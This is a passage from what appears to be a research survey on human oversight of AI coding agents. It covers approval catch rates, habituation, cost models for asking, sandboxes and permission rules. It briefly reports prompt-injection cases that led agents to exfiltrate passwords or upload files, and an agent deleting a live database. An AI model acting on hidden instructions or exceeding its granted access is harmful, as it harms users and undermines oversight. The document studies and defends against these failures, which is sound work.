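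Anthropic had an interest in the result because it published the experiment to support making the automatic reviewer the default in its own product. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, accepted that constant approval requests do not keep people safe, but pointed out that the reviewer still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

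The same post includes some evidence from real work. From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the automatic reviewer.

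These users had something to lose, which answers one objection to the experiment. But they chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have had different tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in one mode, the share of serious ones would be lower there even if both modes were equally safe.

### An approval game and a simulated assistant

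People do much better when they expect dangerous requests and see them often. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reported results from a public browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. The data covered more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were harmful, and players' average accuracy was 66.3%, which Wauters describes as missing one threat in three.

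Accuracy can be misleading in such a game. About 66% of requests were harmless, so a player who approved everything would be about 66% accurate. Wauters also gives miss rates by type of threat, which support the one-in-three description. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but 35.0% of commands that reached outside the task, for example to read stored passwords. A test containing only blatant deletions would therefore overstate how many threats users catch.

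Some players caught threats by refusing nearly everything. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% of players did so while refusing at most one in five harmless commands. Players refused `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although in the game it was a routine deletion of generated files. By contrast, 7% of players approved every request, even though the game was about spotting dangerous ones.

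Players also overlooked information already on the screen. They approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's log just above the request showed that the script sent a report to an outside server. Their miss rates rose towards the end of a run, but Wauters notes that either fatigue or the approaching deadline could explain this.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran a more controlled test with a simulated assistant and participants from outside the software industry. In one group, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions during a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

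The result depended heavily on what counted as a bad action. One of the seven unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants approved. Many of them may have read the request and welcomed the call. Participants blocked the other six actions about 68% of the time.

| Test | People | Share of requests they ought to refuse | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
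| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | 39% | 59.6% |
| Wauters | Players of a public game, over 40,000 runs | About 34% | About 66% |

The differences fit the finding that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in airport screeners. But the three tests also differed in their participants, their commands and what people knew about the purpose, so rarity may explain only part of the gap. The game and the simulated day show that people can recognize many bad requests when they are looking for them. When people are busy with something else, developers should expect a figure closer to 13.6%.

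None of this is a replication of the 1,053-tester study. A replication would need researchers who don't sell the agent, and participants who are doing their own work and get one dangerous request among many ordinary ones. Evidence is also missing on how well AI company employees review agent activity that automatic monitors have flagged. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have planted failures to test the monitors, but that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

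### When developers say they read requests

Surveys can help explain when people pay attention, but they cannot measure a catch rate, because people do not know which dangerous requests they missed. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Besides the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Many look at only part of a request, with 31.8% checking which file it names and 25.2% focusing on the command or title. Someone who checks only the file name may not notice that the agent wants to delete the file.

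In the survey, 63.6% said they examine unexpected requests more carefully, and 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in an isolated environment, which is reasonable if the isolation holds. Others were short of time. One said that reading every request defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something."

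The answers also depend on how researchers word the question. In the same survey, 70.1% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. When answering the first question, some may have been thinking of the limits they set in advance, or of their general concern about access.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approve seven kinds of action without close review. Of these users, 64% said they often do so for at least one kind, 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected services. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. The two surveys had different respondents, but such a rule protects only people who notice that a request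 would break it.

Programmers who closely reviewed agents' code were not clearly more careful with permission requests. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. People who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents approved without close review more often (70% compared with 43%), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey cannot show why, but it offers little evidence that warning developers about incidents will make them read requests.

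Some experienced users may supervise agents by interrupting them rather than by approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

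Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate, like the approval rate, does not show how many harmful actions people failed to stop. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In another 17%, people interrupted because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Someone who is watching can interrupt a long task, but may be too late to stop a deletion that takes less than a second.

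### A procedure for measuring the catch rate

A useful log includes more than users' answers to permission requests. For each request, a developer can also record the exact text on the screen, the kind of action, how long the person took to answer, and how many requests came earlier in the session. The log should also show whether a person, a standing rule or an automatic reviewer made the decision. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they log or audit what their agents do.

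Response times can sometimes rule out careful reading, since nobody reads a long, unfamiliar command in half a second. A long delay is ambiguous because the user may have been reading or away from the computer.

Having someone judge a sample of the refused requests afterwards also helps. In the example at the start of this section, about one in three of the careful user's refusals stopped a harmful action, compared with about one in 22 of the careless user's. Judging approved requests takes more work, because fewer than 1% of the careless user's approvals were harmful. A reviewer would have to examine about 1,100 of them to find ten mistakes.

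Planted requests give a more direct answer if they are realistic. They should look like the usual permission prompts, suit the task in progress, and cover several kinds of harm. Before using a request, the evaluator should show it to a few experienced people, giving them plenty of time but only the information a user would have. If they would approve it, the request is a poor test, like the call to the airport. The evaluator should also include some harmless requests that look unusual, because otherwise a person who refuses everything unfamiliar would appear to be a perfect supervisor.

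To study fatigue, the evaluator should randomly assign each person an early or late test, then compare the two groups, counting only people who received at least 50 requests. This minimum avoids comparing people with short sessions to people with long ones.

Tests at work briefly deceive people, so employers need their consent. An employer can tell users that occasional test requests will appear, without saying when, and let them opt out. The planted command should not run, even if the user approves it. As soon as the user responds, the software should explain that the request was a test and bring back the real request it replaced. Evaluators should not run tests during emergencies, when a false alarm could distract somebody from a real one. They should also report results for groups rather than individuals, because one or two answers are too few to judge a person and people who fear punishment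 may start refusing harmless requests.

Frequent tests change the behaviour they measure. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to search for a letter T among L shapes, with a T present in 10% of the ordinary displays. Some students also saw 50 extra displays mixed in with 250 ordinary ones. Each extra display contained a T and was followed by feedback. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Further experiments suggested that people improved because targets seemed more common, and that they improved mainly at finding the kind of target shown in the extra displays.

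This is useful for training, but it means that people who are tested often may catch more harmful requests than people who are never tested. For a programmer who gets 200 requests a week, two of them harmful, one test a week increases the number of harmful-looking requests by half. One test every three months increases it by about 4%. An evaluator who wants an undistorted measurement should therefore test many people, and each of them rarely.

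The number of tests depends on the question. These figures use the usual 95% confidence level and assume one test per person:

| Question | Planted requests needed |
|---|---|
| What is the catch rate, within 5 percentage points, if it is near 14%? | About 180 |
| What is it, within 5 points, if it is near 50%? | About 385 |
| Does it fall from 17% early to 5% late? (80% chance of detecting the fall) | About 100 early and 100 late |
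| Do people miss fewer than 1% of dangerous requests? | About 300, with no misses |

Waiting for real harmful requests would take far longer. If 1% of requests are harmful, an evaluator would need about 18,000 requests from ordinary use to get 180 harmful ones, and somebody would have to judge which were harmful. One programmer who receives 200 requests a week would need 90 weeks to reach that total.

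The true base rate of harmful requests may be even lower. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is only a rough guide, because somebody presumably wanted to send many of those emails, and some reversible actions are harmful. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the evaluator would need 180,000 requests.

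Testing the same person repeatedly adds less information than testing different people, because someone who never reads requests will probably fail every test. Giving 18 programmers ten tests each produces 180 answers, but the average catch rate could be almost as uncertain as if each programmer had taken only one test.

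## Working out when an interruption is worth its cost

Interrupting the programmer to ask about a deletion makes sense if the harm she is likely to prevent outweighs the time and concentration she loses. A developer can roughly estimate both. The harm she is likely to prevent depends on how bad the action would be and how likely she is to refuse it.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Software designers worked on this problem long before language models could run commands. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, an experimental assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened a message that suggested lunch the next day, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

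Horvitz assigned each outcome a value between zero and one, then weighted the values by their probabilities. If *g* is the probability that the user wants an appointment:

expected value of acting = *g* × (value if wanted) + (1 − *g*) × (value if unwanted)

The same sum gives the expected values of asking and of doing nothing, and the program picks the highest. Suppose the values are these:

| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
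|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Act | 1 | 0 |

Doing nothing is then best when *g* is below 25%, asking is best between 25% and 80%, and acting is best above 80%. The values can change from minute to minute. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more damage when the user is concentrating on something else, and the same is true of an unwanted question. If the value of a needless question falls from 0.8 to 0.6, asking is best only between 40% and 75%. The program should then more often leave the user alone, but also more often act without asking.

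LookOut's worst mistake was to open a calendar nobody wanted. Horvitz could also assume that the user's answer was reliable, since people know whether they want to make an appointment. But a programmer who approves her fortieth request of the day may not know what she has approved.

### What an interruption costs

The interruption cost, *c*, is everything the person and the task lose because of a request, and lost time is only part of it. In a 2008 experiment reported in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a personnel manager and answer batches of 12 emails. During some batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with a question about every two minutes.

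Excluding the time spent on the questions, people took about 20.5 minutes over the interrupted batches and 22.8 minutes over the uninterrupted ones. They made no more errors when interrupted, though their emails were slightly shorter. Their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration and effort. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to leave time for interruptions they expect. A developer who timed only the work would conclude that interruptions help and would miss the added stress, frustration and effort.

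Questions about personnel matters, the subject of the emails, were about as disruptive as questions about hot dogs for the company party. A permission request may therefore be disruptive even when it concerns the project the user is working on.

Interruptions probably disrupt programming more than routine email, because a programmer has to keep more in mind. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from on-screen interruptions while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. Hardly any permission requests would be worthwhile if each took that long to recover from, but pressing a key to allow `npm test` while watching the agent work probably takes a few seconds. The time lost to the same request could vary a hundredfold, depending on what the user is doing when it arrives.

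Surveys of developers also suggest that supervising agents is hard work, even when the agents save effort overall. Half of the 203 developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said that agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code they had not written. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

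People may be poor judges of how often they change tasks. *Evolving with AI* (2026) found that the number of context switches rose by about 6.4 each month among developers who used AI tools and fell by about 7.6 among those who didn't. In the accompanying survey, 53.2% said that AI tools had not changed how often they switched. The study covered AI tools in general, so permission requests may have had little to do with the increase.

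The wait for an answer can cost more than the answer itself. In the model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a person is free to respond in any given period with probability *a*, so the agent waits 1/*a* periods on average. If each period of waiting costs *w*:

*c* = cost of answering + *w*/*a*

If time is divided into one-minute periods, an agent waits two minutes on average for a user who is free in half of them, and an hour for a user who is free in one out of 60. The wait may be longer for all agents when several share one user. An agent can use this time to search for information it lacks, but it can't get permission by searching.

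### The rule when the user catches every mistake

Suppose an agent is about to take an action that the user may want to refuse. Let *p* be the base rate for actions of this kind, and *H* the harm if a bad one runs. Acting without asking then costs *pH* on average. If the user is a perfect approver, who refuses every harmful action and allows every harmless one, asking costs only the interruption. The agent should ask when:

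*pH* > *c*

Suppose one interruption takes 30 seconds of the user's time, counted as a loss of 1 unit. A harm of 1,000 units is then a little over eight hours of work. If *p* is 0.5%, the expected loss is 5 units from acting without asking and 1 from asking, so the agent should ask. If *p* is 0.05%, the expected loss from acting falls to 0.5 units, so the request isn't worth making.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a threshold for the agent's confidence that it is right. The agent should escalate when its confidence is below 1 minus the ratio of the escalation cost to the cost of an error. This is the same rule, because an agent with accurate confidence is 1 − *p* sure that the action is fine:

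1 − *p* < 1 − *c*/*H*

Subtracting 1 from both sides and multiplying by −*H* gives *pH* > *c*. With a harm of 1,000 and an interruption cost of 1, the threshold is 99.9%, so an agent that is 99.5% sure should still ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the agent's confidence is accurate. In their model, the person's preference defines the correct decision, so an escalated decision can't go wrong.

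### Adding the catch rate

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. A user who approves a harmful action suffers both the interruption and the harm. The expected loss from asking therefore includes the harm she fails to stop, which depends on her catch rate, *d*.

The agent can also leave the action undone. This costs nothing if the action would have been harmful, but if it was harmless the user loses its value, *V*. Suppose *V* is 3, because she can do the job herself in a minute and a half. With *p* at 0.5%, *H* at 1,000 and *c* at 1, the options compare like this:

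| Option | Expected cost | If *d* = 1 | If *d* = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | *pH* | 5 | 5 |
| Ask | *c* + (1 − *d*)*pH* | 1 | 5.32 |
| Leave it undone | (1 − *p*)*V* | 2.985 | 2.985 |

Asking is the best option with a perfect approver, but the worst with a user who catches only 13.6% of harmful actions. Her review prevents an expected harm of 0.68 (13.6% of 5), which is less than the loss of 1 from interrupting her.

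Asking is generally better than acting when *dpH* > *c*, which in this example means the user has to catch more than 20% of harmful actions. She has to catch more than about 60% for asking to be better than leaving the action undone. Yan's participants caught 59.6%, which would be just short of that.

Users also refuse some harmless requests. If *f* is the share they refuse, asking loses a further (1 − *p*)*fV*. With *f* at 2%, that is only 0.06 here, but the loss is larger when the action is more valuable or the user refuses anything unfamiliar.

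*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a comparable threshold for a small language model that can pass its work to a larger one. If the larger model is right with probability *q*, and the penalty is *γ* for escalating and *L* for an error, the small model should escalate its finished work when its own chance of being right is below *q* − *γ*/*L*. Here too, an unreliable reviewer makes escalation less attractive.

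Shaikh's larger model is only partly comparable to a human approver, though. The model writes a new answer, which may be wrong when the original was right, while a user asked for permission can only allow or refuse what the agent proposed. If she approves everything, the result is the same as if the agent had never asked, apart from the wasted time.

A low catch rate is often a reason to find a safer way to do the job. For instance, before deleting the eleven branches, the agent could save a copy of each where the programmer's colleagues can find it. Suppose this costs 0.5 in time and storage and reduces the harm of a mistaken deletion from 1,000 to 20, the cost of restoring the branches. The expected cost is then 0.5 plus 0.1 for the remaining risk, or 0.6, which is lower than the expected cost of asking even a perfect approver.

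### How each request weakens the next

So far, this section has considered each request separately. But requests cause habituation, so each one may lower the catch rate for later ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats the user's attention as a limited resource that each request depletes.

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If 50 requests caused the whole decline and contributed equally, each lowered the catch rate by 0.12/50, or 0.0024. Suppose the agent will later ask for approval of 20 more actions, each with an expected loss of 5 if nobody stops it. Their combined expected loss is 100, so one extra request now adds 0.0024 × 100, or 0.24, to the expected loss later.

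If *h* is this habituation cost, asking is better than acting when:

*dpH* > *c* + *h*

In the example, a request now costs 1.24, not counting harm the user misses. Early requests have the highest habituation cost because they affect every later request. In a session of 50 requests, each about an action with an expected loss of 5, the first request adds 0.59 in habituation cost and the last adds none until the next session.

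The straight-line decline is an assumption, and the requests may not have caused all of the drop in the catch rate. If each request instead removed about 2.4% of the remaining catch rate, the rate would fall by 0.0041 between the first and second requests, but by only 0.0012 between the fiftieth and fifty-first. Attention may fade even faster at the start, as the Batman experiment by Vance and colleagues suggested.

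Research on learning to defer offers other models of fatigue. In this field, a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert, such as a radiologist. Many methods assume the expert is equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates experts whose accuracy rises briefly as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. In the simulation, only the cases passed to the expert add to fatigue.

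On one example curve, stretched over 100 cases, accuracy peaks after five cases and then falls from nearly 100% towards 70%. According to the curve's formula, an extra case lowers accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points around the 10th case, 0.75 points around the 38th, and almost nothing around the 90th. If approvals followed such a curve, a needless request would reduce accuracy most in the middle of a session. Near the end, an extra request would make little difference, whether it was needed or not.

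Zhang and colleagues trained a system to account for how much work the expert had already done. On four sets of images, it was generally more accurate than methods that assumed the expert's performance stayed constant, however many cases went to the expert. But the simulated experts in the tests tired in the same general way as those in training, and they never recovered during a session. The results support planning for fatigue when a developer knows roughly what form it takes, but nobody yet knows that for permission requests.

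Another approach is to track the person's performance without assuming that it follows a particular curve. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of patients without cancer whom they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper proposes a system that hands a case to the expert when the expert's current chance of being right is at least as high as its own. The system estimates the expert's chance partly from whether the expert was right on recent cases.

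The system can learn this only from cases it passed on, and only if somebody later checks the answers. Both problems are worse with permission requests. Most mistaken approvals go unnoticed, and requests planted as tests have to be rare to avoid changing what they measure. An agent that stops asking because the user seems tired also gets no evidence of when she has recovered. It could assume some recovery after a long break, but a developer would have to test how much to assume.

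### When the user is not reading, may the agent just act?

The same arithmetic can favor acting without asking. Suppose the deletion is worth 30 to the user instead of 3, with everything else unchanged. The expected loss is now 29.85 from leaving the branches in place, 5.32 from asking a user who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, and 5 from deleting the branches without asking, so the agent should delete them. By this reasoning, the less carefully people read requests, the more an agent may do without asking them. This is troubling, because a developer who wore users out with pointless requests could use it to argue for no longer asking them about anything.

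The rule covers only discretionary requests, which the agent is free to make or skip. This objection would defeat the rule if the rule also covered required requests. A request is required when somebody with authority over the action has decided that it must not go ahead without approval. For example, a company may require a person to approve every payment, or the programmer may have told the agent to ask before it touches the shared server.

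The agent must also respect access limits and refusals, regardless of the catch rate. If it has no password for the shared server, the programmer's inattention doesn't entitle it to find one. If she refuses the deletion, the agent can't discount her answer on the grounds that she probably wasn't reading, or look for another command that does the same thing.

An approval grants authority as well as checking for mistakes, and the cost rule values only the check. When people stop reading the prompts, they catch fewer mistakes, but the agent gains no right to decide for them. Other people may also be at risk. The branches on the server belong to the programmer's colleagues, who never agreed to accept a loss of 1,000 to save her 30 seconds.

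When a request is required, the agent may not act without approval, but it can choose the remaining option with the lowest cost. If the deletion is worth 30, the agent should ask, at a cost of 5.32, of which 0.32 is due to the requirement. If the deletion is worth 3, the agent should leave it undone. In both cases, the low catch rate gives the developer a reason to look for a safer method, add a second reviewer or reduce the agent's access.

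Somebody still has to decide which actions require a permission request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that irreversible actions such as deleting files, sending emails and making purchases "always warrant approval". It also recommends considering whether an action affects other people, how much it costs, whether the agent has done it before in that setting, and how confident the agent is about what the user wants.

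Reversibility is a sensible place to start, but "always" is too broad if it means a new request each time. Deleting a temporary file that the agent made a minute ago is irreversible but harmless. Asking before every such deletion would use up the attention the user needs for requests about the shared branches. A narrower requirement could cover irreversible actions that affect other people or anything the agent did not create. The user could also approve some of these in advance with a standing rule.

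A developer who wants an agent to finish more tasks has an incentive to classify awkward requests as discretionary. That classification is therefore safer in the hands of the people who would be harmed, or of an organization that answers to them. The agent shouldn't be able to reclassify a request during a task.

### Acting first and accepting corrections

Sometimes an agent can act at once because the user can easily correct the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for clarifying questions. It introduces REVOIR, a method that estimates how much better the agent would do if it had the user's answer.

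Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, without saying which version of the film. REVOIR uses a language model to list several things the user might mean and judge how likely each is. For each possible meaning, it simulates the user's reply to a clarifying question and scores the answer the agent could then give. The value of asking is the average of these scores, minus a penalty for the user's effort in reading the question and replying.

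The value of acting is the expected score of an immediate answer. If the user can correct that answer, REVOIR adds to this value the expected benefit of a second attempt, minus a penalty for having to write the correction. The agent asks only if asking has a higher value than acting.

Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to ask, because a question has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the user replied. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that asked questions to reduce its uncertainty, using a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and simulated users. With the largest allowance for reading and writing, that version asked 9.1 questions per conversation and scored 0.536 out of 1 for correctness, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.553. Answering without asking any questions scored 0.495.

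When users could correct the answer, REVOIR relied on them to do so. At the same allowance, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, for a total of 3.9 instead of 5.6, and correctness rose slightly to 0.562. At the tightest allowance, however, the total rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

In another test, an agent prepared meals for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given other users' preferences as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%.

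The same reasoning applies to permission requests if the user can notice a mistake and undo it. Let *n* be the probability that she notices in time, and *k* the cost of undoing the action. Acting without asking then costs:

*p*[*nk* + (1 − *n*)*H*]

With *p* at 0.5%, *H* at 1,000 and *k* at 20, the cost of acting is 0.59 if she notices nine mistakes in ten, which is less than the cost of asking a perfect approver. If she notices only half, the cost rises to 2.55. An undo button is therefore a good substitute for a permission request only when somebody is likely to notice the mistake. If nothing can restore the branches, *k* equals *H* and the cost of acting is *pH* again.

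Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested inattentive users, who answered some questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR remained accurate even when most replies were like this. The result is less reassuring for permission requests, because a "yes" given out of habit looks the same as a considered one, whereas a user who tells the agent to guess is clearly not helping.

REVOIR also looks only one question or correction ahead, and its results come from simulated users. People who reviewed 89 of the conversations agreed with the simulated user in 72 of them about whether the final answer was satisfactory. That agreement is good enough for comparing methods, but it doesn't show how long real people would keep answering questions or correcting mistakes.

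### The numbers that are hardest to estimate

The base rate, *p*, is hard to estimate accurately enough because the rule depends on small differences between small numbers. In the running example, an agent that estimates the risk at 0.05% when it is really 0.5% will act without asking, although with a perfect approver it should ask. Its estimate is off by less than half a percentage point. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found language models overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition they tested, often by far more than that. They also prove that expected cost rises with the size of this bias, in either direction.

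Shaikh shows mathematically that errors in the confidence estimate limit how well an escalation rule can perform, and argues that improving the estimate helps more than refining the rule. A developer can avoid relying on the agent's confidence by estimating *p* from logs of similar actions. But to be 95% confident that a class of actions is harmful less than once in 1,000 times, someone would have to check about 3,000 of them and find none harmful. An average can also hide exceptions. For example, deleting branches may nearly always be safe, except on a server that other people use.

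The harm, *H*, may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. A deleted branch might exist on a colleague's laptop, or it might hold the only copy of a month's work. Here is the running example with different values of *H*:

| Harm, *H* | Act | Ask, *d* = 1 | Ask, *d* = 0.136 | Leave undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.43 | 2.985 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 | 5.32 | 2.985 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 1 | 44.2 | 2.985 |

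With the inattentive user, the best choice changes from acting to leaving the job undone at a harm of about 600, between the first two rows. Above that, the exact harm doesn't affect the decision. A developer can therefore often sort actions into broad classes of harm and spend more effort on those near a boundary.

The catch rate also varies with the kind of threat, as Wauters's approval game showed, so a developer needs a separate estimate of *d* for each kind of action.

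Horvitz points out that designers and users can also set thresholds directly, without estimating anything. They are then implicitly judging how much harm justifies an interruption, and they can use the formula to work out that amount. Suppose a developer makes an agent ask about a kind of action that is harmful once in 10,000 times, purely to catch mistakes. If the approver catches every mistake, the prompts are worthwhile only when the harm is worse than losing the time taken by 10,000 interruptions, or about two working weeks at 30 seconds each. If the approver catches 13.6% of mistakes, the harm would have to be worse than losing 15 working weeks. An action that could do that much damage needs more protection than a check that misses six mistakes in seven.

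## Removing requests that do not need a person

Of the programmer's 200 requests a week, 198 are for actions she has no reason to refuse. A developer can settle many of these in advance, with standing rules or a sandbox that makes some actions impossible. An automatic reviewer can handle others as they come up. The sandbox is the firmest of these options, and the reviewer is the most flexible.

### What a sandbox confines

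A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around a program. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the one in Claude Code. Commands that the agent runs can change files only in the current project folder and can reach the internet only through a separate program that checks each address against an approved list. The same limits apply to any script that a command starts. This helps with requests such as `python3 setup.py`, because the user has less need to know what a script contains if it can do little damage.

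The limits on file access and internet access depend on each other. An agent with free access to the internet could send out private files, and an agent that could change any file on the computer could give itself internet access.

The agent works without asking inside the boundary and sends the user a request only when it needs something outside. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, this reduced permission requests by 84%. With that reduction, the programmer would get 32 requests a week instead of 200. The deletion on the shared server would probably still be among them. If the other harmful action were too, the base rate would rise from 1% to about 6%. Anthropic doesn't report whether users judged the remaining requests more carefully.

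Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, which it describes as illustrative. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex can normally edit files and run commands in the project folder but has no internet access. It also can't change the folder where Git, the version-control program, stores the project's history, so even deleting a local branch would require approval.

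A sandbox matters most to people who can't judge permission requests. Anthropic's engineers argue that office workers shouldn't have to evaluate shell commands. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, therefore runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user chooses to share.

Limits of this kind also work when the user makes the mistake. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending stored passwords to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Asking the employee for permission might not have helped, since the employee had given the instructions, but a sandbox that kept the passwords out of Claude's reach would have.

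### What a sandbox breaks

Ordinary work often needs something outside the project folder. Installing a package requires the internet, and a test may need a database that runs elsewhere on the computer. Each exception takes time to set up, and the requests continue until someone does so. Trębacz and colleagues report that these restrictions frustrate users, and that some respond by switching the sandbox off.

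Exceptions can also allow more than the user intended. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so its sandbox allowed that address. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload the user's other files to a stranger's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed this by checking whose account each message used. It concluded that approving an address means approving everything a program can do there. If the programmer approves the shared server so her agent can download code, she may also be allowing it to delete branches.

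OpenAI uses more detailed rules for its own staff. They let Codex reach the internet addresses OpenAI expects it to need, block those OpenAI doesn't want it to reach, and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

Isolation caused other problems for Cowork. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so when the machine failed to start, users had no working agent to help them fix it. Anthropic moved the agent out of the virtual machine and left only the agent's code execution inside. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor the virtual machine. Administrators can now retrieve records of what happened there, but only afterwards.

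A sandbox also does not protect the files inside it. An agent can still ruin the project it is working on, so developers combine sandboxes with version control or backups.

### How standing rules widen

Some useful actions have to cross the boundary, and a user can decide in advance how to handle these by setting standing rules. In Claude Code, a rule can allow a command, refuse it, or require permission each time. According to Anthropic's documentation, rules that refuse an action apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission requests. An instruction given in conversation, such as "don't push", is less reliable because Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens a long session.

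How much a rule covers depends on its wording. The rule `Bash(npm test)` allows one command. `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that starts a Python program, and a Python program can do nearly anything the user can. Someone who is tired of approving small scripts one at a time may write the second rule without intending to allow so much.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule by hand to allow shell commands. It says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing. Anthropic does not specify whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. It also reports growth of about five percentage points every five weeks.

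In the same figures, 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. The 62% includes both people who permanently allowed `npm test` and people who turned off every check.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. A sizable minority of Codex users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no permission requests.

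*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, by Wang, Li and Tian, calls this gradual widening "scope creep". Clicking "always allow" saves time immediately, while nothing prompts the user to narrow the permission later. Of the 21 agent products they surveyed in April 2026, only two offered a way to narrow permissions that had grown too broad. They blame an overly permissive sandbox for a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database.

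OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends narrow rules, such as one that allows `cargo test`, over rules that allow everything beginning with "python" or "curl". Claude Code goes further in auto mode, which has an automatic reviewer, and suspends rules broad enough to allow almost any code until the user leaves that mode. A developer could also make broad rules expire unless the user renews them, so that permissions could shrink as well as grow.

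### A test of rules that users write

Users might write better rules if they described consequences instead of commands. Yan tested this in the simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the study's 113 participants, 34 approved or refused every action, 44 had an automatic reviewer, and 35 wrote their own rules.

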